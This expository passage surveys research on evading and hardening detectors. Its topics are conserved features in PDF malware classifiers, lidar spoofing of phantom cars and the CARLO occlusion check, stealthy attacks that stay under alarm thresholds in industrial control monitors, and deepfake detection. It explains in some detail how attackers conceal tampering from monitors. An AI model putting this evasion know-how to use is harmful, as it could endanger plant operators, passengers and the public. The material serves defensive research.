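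Tong and colleagues looked for *conserved features*, which an attacker cannot change individually without losing the malicious function. They deleted each object from a malicious file in turn and reopened the file in a sandbox. If the file still behaved maliciously, the object was not essential. They then replaced each remaining object with one from a harmless file and tested again. The results differed between files, so they combined them and dropped any feature that was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was essential in. Only 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features remained, most of them related to scripts or to actions that run when the file opens.

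They then repeated the training but barred the simplified attacker from changing those features. The table shows the share of the 100 files on which EvadeML failed.

| Classifier | Original | Trained against the simplified attacker | Same, with conserved features fixed | Trained against EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |

Training against EvadeML itself looks at least as good, but the robustness it gave didn't carry over to other attacks. MalGAN, which only adds features to a file, in most cases reduced the robustness of classifiers trained against EvadeML to 0%. The classifiers trained with conserved features fixed stopped it every time.

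Ordinary statistics would not have found these features. When the researchers limited a classifier to the 8 features that best separated malicious from harmless files, only 3 of them were conserved features. The classifier needed 510 features to include all 8 conserved ones. Many of the clearest differences between malicious and harmless files exist because attackers are lazy and, for example, don't fill in an author's name. An attacker can easily fix those.

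A conserved feature can also be common in harmless files, which have pages and sometimes scripts. A version of SL2013 that used only the 8 conserved features withstood EvadeML completely, but on ordinary files it missed 11% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones.

Attackers can also hide a conserved feature without removing it. The PDF format allows an alternative spelling of the names that mark scripts. PDF software can read this spelling, but the feature extractor of a third classifier, PDFRate, could not. A version of PDFRate that used only conserved features then caught none of the attacks. The constraint still held, because the attackers needed their script, but the extractor failed to detect it. A version trained on all the features, with the conserved ones fixed, still withstood 98% of the attacks.

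The method covers only features that are either present or absent. Tong and colleagues suspect that conserved features may be harder to find among continuous quantities, such as the samples of a sound recording.

### A car that does not block the light

A lidar sensor fires laser pulses in fixed directions and times their reflections, so each returning pulse gives one point in space. An attacker at the roadside can add false points by firing pulses at the sensor. If these points make the software detect a car a few metres ahead, the vehicle may brake hard and injure its passengers.

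A real car 5 to 8 metres away produces about 2,000 points, but earlier attackers had faked one with 60. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, suspected that this worked because networks learn from many real cars that have few points because they are far away or partly hidden behind other cars. They moved the points from 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones to just in front of the sensor. Three networks of different designs still detected every car, with nearly the same confidence. None had learned that a nearby car in plain view should produce many more points. Fakes built this way fooled the networks about 80% of the time on average, and the attackers needed no access to the networks.

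The researchers' defence, CARLO, uses the fact that solid objects block light. Whenever a network detects a car, CARLO looks at all the points in the car's direction and calculates

*g* = points behind the car / all points in that direction.

Suppose 2,000 pulses are aimed at where the car should be. The researchers' equipment could fake at most 200 returns, so at least 1,800 pulses would pass through, and *g*, the fraction that pass through, would be at least 0.9. A real car would stop nearly all 2,000. Where this measure is inconclusive, CARLO uses a slower one, which divides the space the car should fill into 25-centimetre cells and counts how many the pulses crossed.

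With 200 false points, attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time without CARLO and less than 9.5% with it. The average success rate over all attack sizes fell from about 80% to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the cars that CARLO rejected were fake, and the few real cars it rejected were at least 40 metres away. Sun and colleagues set the thresholds using simulated fakes as well as real cars, but the emptiness values measured for the two groups did not overlap, so the exact thresholds mattered little.

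Training the networks on faked scenes helped much less. It cut the attack's success from 84% to 70% on one network and from 88% to 80% on another, and made them worse at finding real cars that were partly hidden. The researchers also rebuilt two published designs that receive the sensor's own view of the scene, where missing reflections are easy to see. Both were as easy to fool as before. Their decisions depended mostly on another view, much as some pulse detectors hardly use the pulse. The researchers then designed a network that had to process the sensor's view first, and attacks on it succeeded only 2.3% of the time. A learned system can therefore enforce a physical constraint, sometimes better than an explicit formula.

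Sun and colleagues also tried to evade CARLO with an attack that would make the network draw a smaller box around the fake car, so that the box would contain less empty space. The attack failed, but it could only shift and rotate a fixed set of points, which barely changes the size of the box. An attacker free to rearrange the points might do better, and the researchers accept that stronger attacks may exist.

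The small number of points an attacker can fake explains CARLO's success more convincingly, but that number depends on the attacker's equipment. Sun and colleagues concede that if someone could fake about 1,500 points, no software working from the lidar data could distinguish the result from a real car, and they recommend that the vehicle brake anyway. An attacker with better lasers could therefore satisfy the check. Without better lasers, the surest way to block 2,000 pulses is to put a solid object in the road, which the vehicle should brake for.

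### How much damage stays under the alarm

Industrial plants run on feedback. Sensors report to a controller, which operates pumps and valves. A *physics-based monitor* predicts each reading and compares the prediction with what the sensor reports. For a water tank, the prediction is

next level = current level + (inflow − outflow) / area of the tank.

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues gave the attacker control of one sensor or one pump and full knowledge of the monitor, including its alarm threshold. This attacker always stays just below the threshold, so the monitor's detection rate is zero by definition, and measures such as AUC cannot show how useful the monitor is. The researchers therefore measured how far the attacker could push the plant per unit of time, and plotted this against the average time between false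 alarms. A lower threshold leaves the attacker less room but produces more false alarms.

They compared two ways of raising an alarm. The simpler one looks at each reading separately and raises an alarm if the prediction error *r* exceeds a threshold τ. The other keeps a running total,

*S*<sub>new</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>old</sub> + *r* − δ),

where δ is an allowance for ordinary noise, and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds τ. Suppose τ is 10, δ is 1, and the monitor predicts each reading from the last reported one, so that errors accumulate. Against the simple test, the attacker can shift every reading by 10 and be off by 100 after ten readings. Against the running total, the attacker can shift the first reading by 11, which uses up the whole threshold, and each later reading by only 1. After ten readings the error is 20. The two tests need different thresholds to give the same number of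 false alarms, but raising τ gives the attacker a bigger jump only once.

In a room-sized water-treatment plant, the attacker tried to overflow a tank and had to under-report its water level by 0.3 metres to do so. With the simple test, the attacker could spill water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. With the running total, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented any spill. That rate is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

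The monitor protected the plant's acid control less well. Water with a pH below 5 damages membranes and pipes. A simple linear model with the running total caught every attack that wasn't designed to stay hidden. But an attacker who stayed below the alarm threshold could get the pH below 5 in less than three minutes against a more complex linear model, and in just over five minutes against the best nonlinear one. No model could prevent this indefinitely, so the monitor only gave the operators more time.

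Urbina and colleagues also simulated an attack on the equipment that regulates a power grid's frequency. With a common type of controller that corrects for accumulated past errors, the frequency returned to normal, because the attacker could stay hidden only by reducing the attack to nothing. The attacker could still cause a short but damaging swing in frequency. The harm an undetected attacker can do therefore depends on the plant's controls as well as on the monitor.

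### Monitors that learned the data and not the plant

Writing equations for a large plant takes a lot of work, so many researchers train monitors on recorded readings instead, hoping the monitors will learn the physics. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) tested four such monitors with attacks that needed no knowledge of the plant. The crudest attack set each false reading to the sensor's usual average and held it there throughout, although no working plant behaves this way. Another attack replayed old readings. The table shows recall, the share of abnormal moments that a monitor flagged.

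| What the monitor learned from | No concealment | Constant readings | Replayed readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor's typical pattern over time | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rules linking many sensors and pumps | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| One sensor's next value, with a running total | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.005 |
| Three sensors together, at two moments | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The rule-based monitor missed the constant readings because its rules applied only when something in the plant changed. The third monitor, which uses a method that Urbina and colleagues had also studied, could easily predict constant readings, so its prediction errors nearly vanished. The tank equation would not have this weakness, because once a valve opened, the predicted level would rise while the reported level stayed the same.

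The fourth monitor was more resistant because it compared several sensors with one another and over time. When the researchers retrained it on a single sensor, all their attacks succeeded. When they removed the comparison over time, holding each sensor at its typical value evaded the monitor. Replaying old readings for two of the three sensors lowered recall only to 0.77, and the monitor failed completely only when the attacker controlled all three.

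The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other monitors, which were not very accurate to begin with. Erba and Tippenhauer also had to rebuild two of them from published descriptions, and could not reproduce the original results for the rule-based one. But their later work supports the same conclusion. *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (2022) tested six learned monitors and found them "in general susceptible". *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) used knowledge of the monitors to evade a wide range of them completely while altering fewer readings.

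Physics-based monitors can also be evaded. In *Zero Residual Attacks on Industrial Control Systems and Stateful Countermeasures*, Ghaeini, Tippenhauer and Zhou describe an attacker who estimates what a running-total monitor expects and matches it. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can report exactly what the equations predict while driving the plant into any state. The physics limits the attacker only while there is some measurement the attacker has not falsified.

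### What a forged recording has to achieve

In these cases, the check limits the effect the attacker wants. Malicious code has to be in the file for a computer to run it. A fake car should stop as many pulses as a real one, but the attacker controls only a few pulses. In the tank, the gap between the reported and true levels causes the overflow, so limiting the gap limits the damage.

A forged recording works if someone believes it, which doesn't require breaking any physical limit. If a politician could have said a sentence, then some possible recording has those words in that voice and stays within the limits of anatomy, breathing and tongue speed. The same is true of a photograph of any scene that could exist. Forgers may still break physical limits because their tools are poor. A forger also controls every sample or pixel in the file, much like a lidar attacker who can fake all 2,000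 points or an attacker who controls every sensor in a plant.

A forged voice has conserved features, because it has to say the forger's words and sound like the right person. But genuine recordings of that person have the same voice and may contain similar words, so these features can't separate real from fake, just as the presence of pages can't identify a malicious PDF. They do limit how much a forger can alter a file to evade a detector. Kassis and Hengartner's signal processing made the fakes sound less like the people they imitated, so it ran into this limit, but Cui and colleagues' retrained vocoder did not.

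Urbina and colleagues' measure could capture this difference. Researchers would fix the rate at which a detector flags genuine recordings, let the forger optimize until a fake passes, and then measure how many listeners the fake convinces. AUC and equal error rate don't measure this. A detector with a low AUC under attack could still be useful if every fake that got past it sounded wrong. A detector that only made evasion take more computing time would score poorly, since the fake would be just as convincing. Nobody appears to have published a curve of this measure for a deepfake detector.

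A forger faces a binding constraint when the recording has to agree with something outside the file. Erba and Tippenhauer give the example of an attacker who replays old footage from a security camera in a public place. The footage may be genuine, but anyone with another view of that place can compare the weather and daylight. Similarly, a fake video of a speech to a large crowd has to match what other people filmed, which the forger can't change. A photograph with a stated time and place has to show the sun in the right position, but a forger can calculate that.

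This protection depends on what the forger claims. A fake of a private phone call, with no date and no other witness, has little outside evidence to contradict it. The main obstacle is then the listener's doubt, which may be weak if the recording says what the listener already expected to hear.
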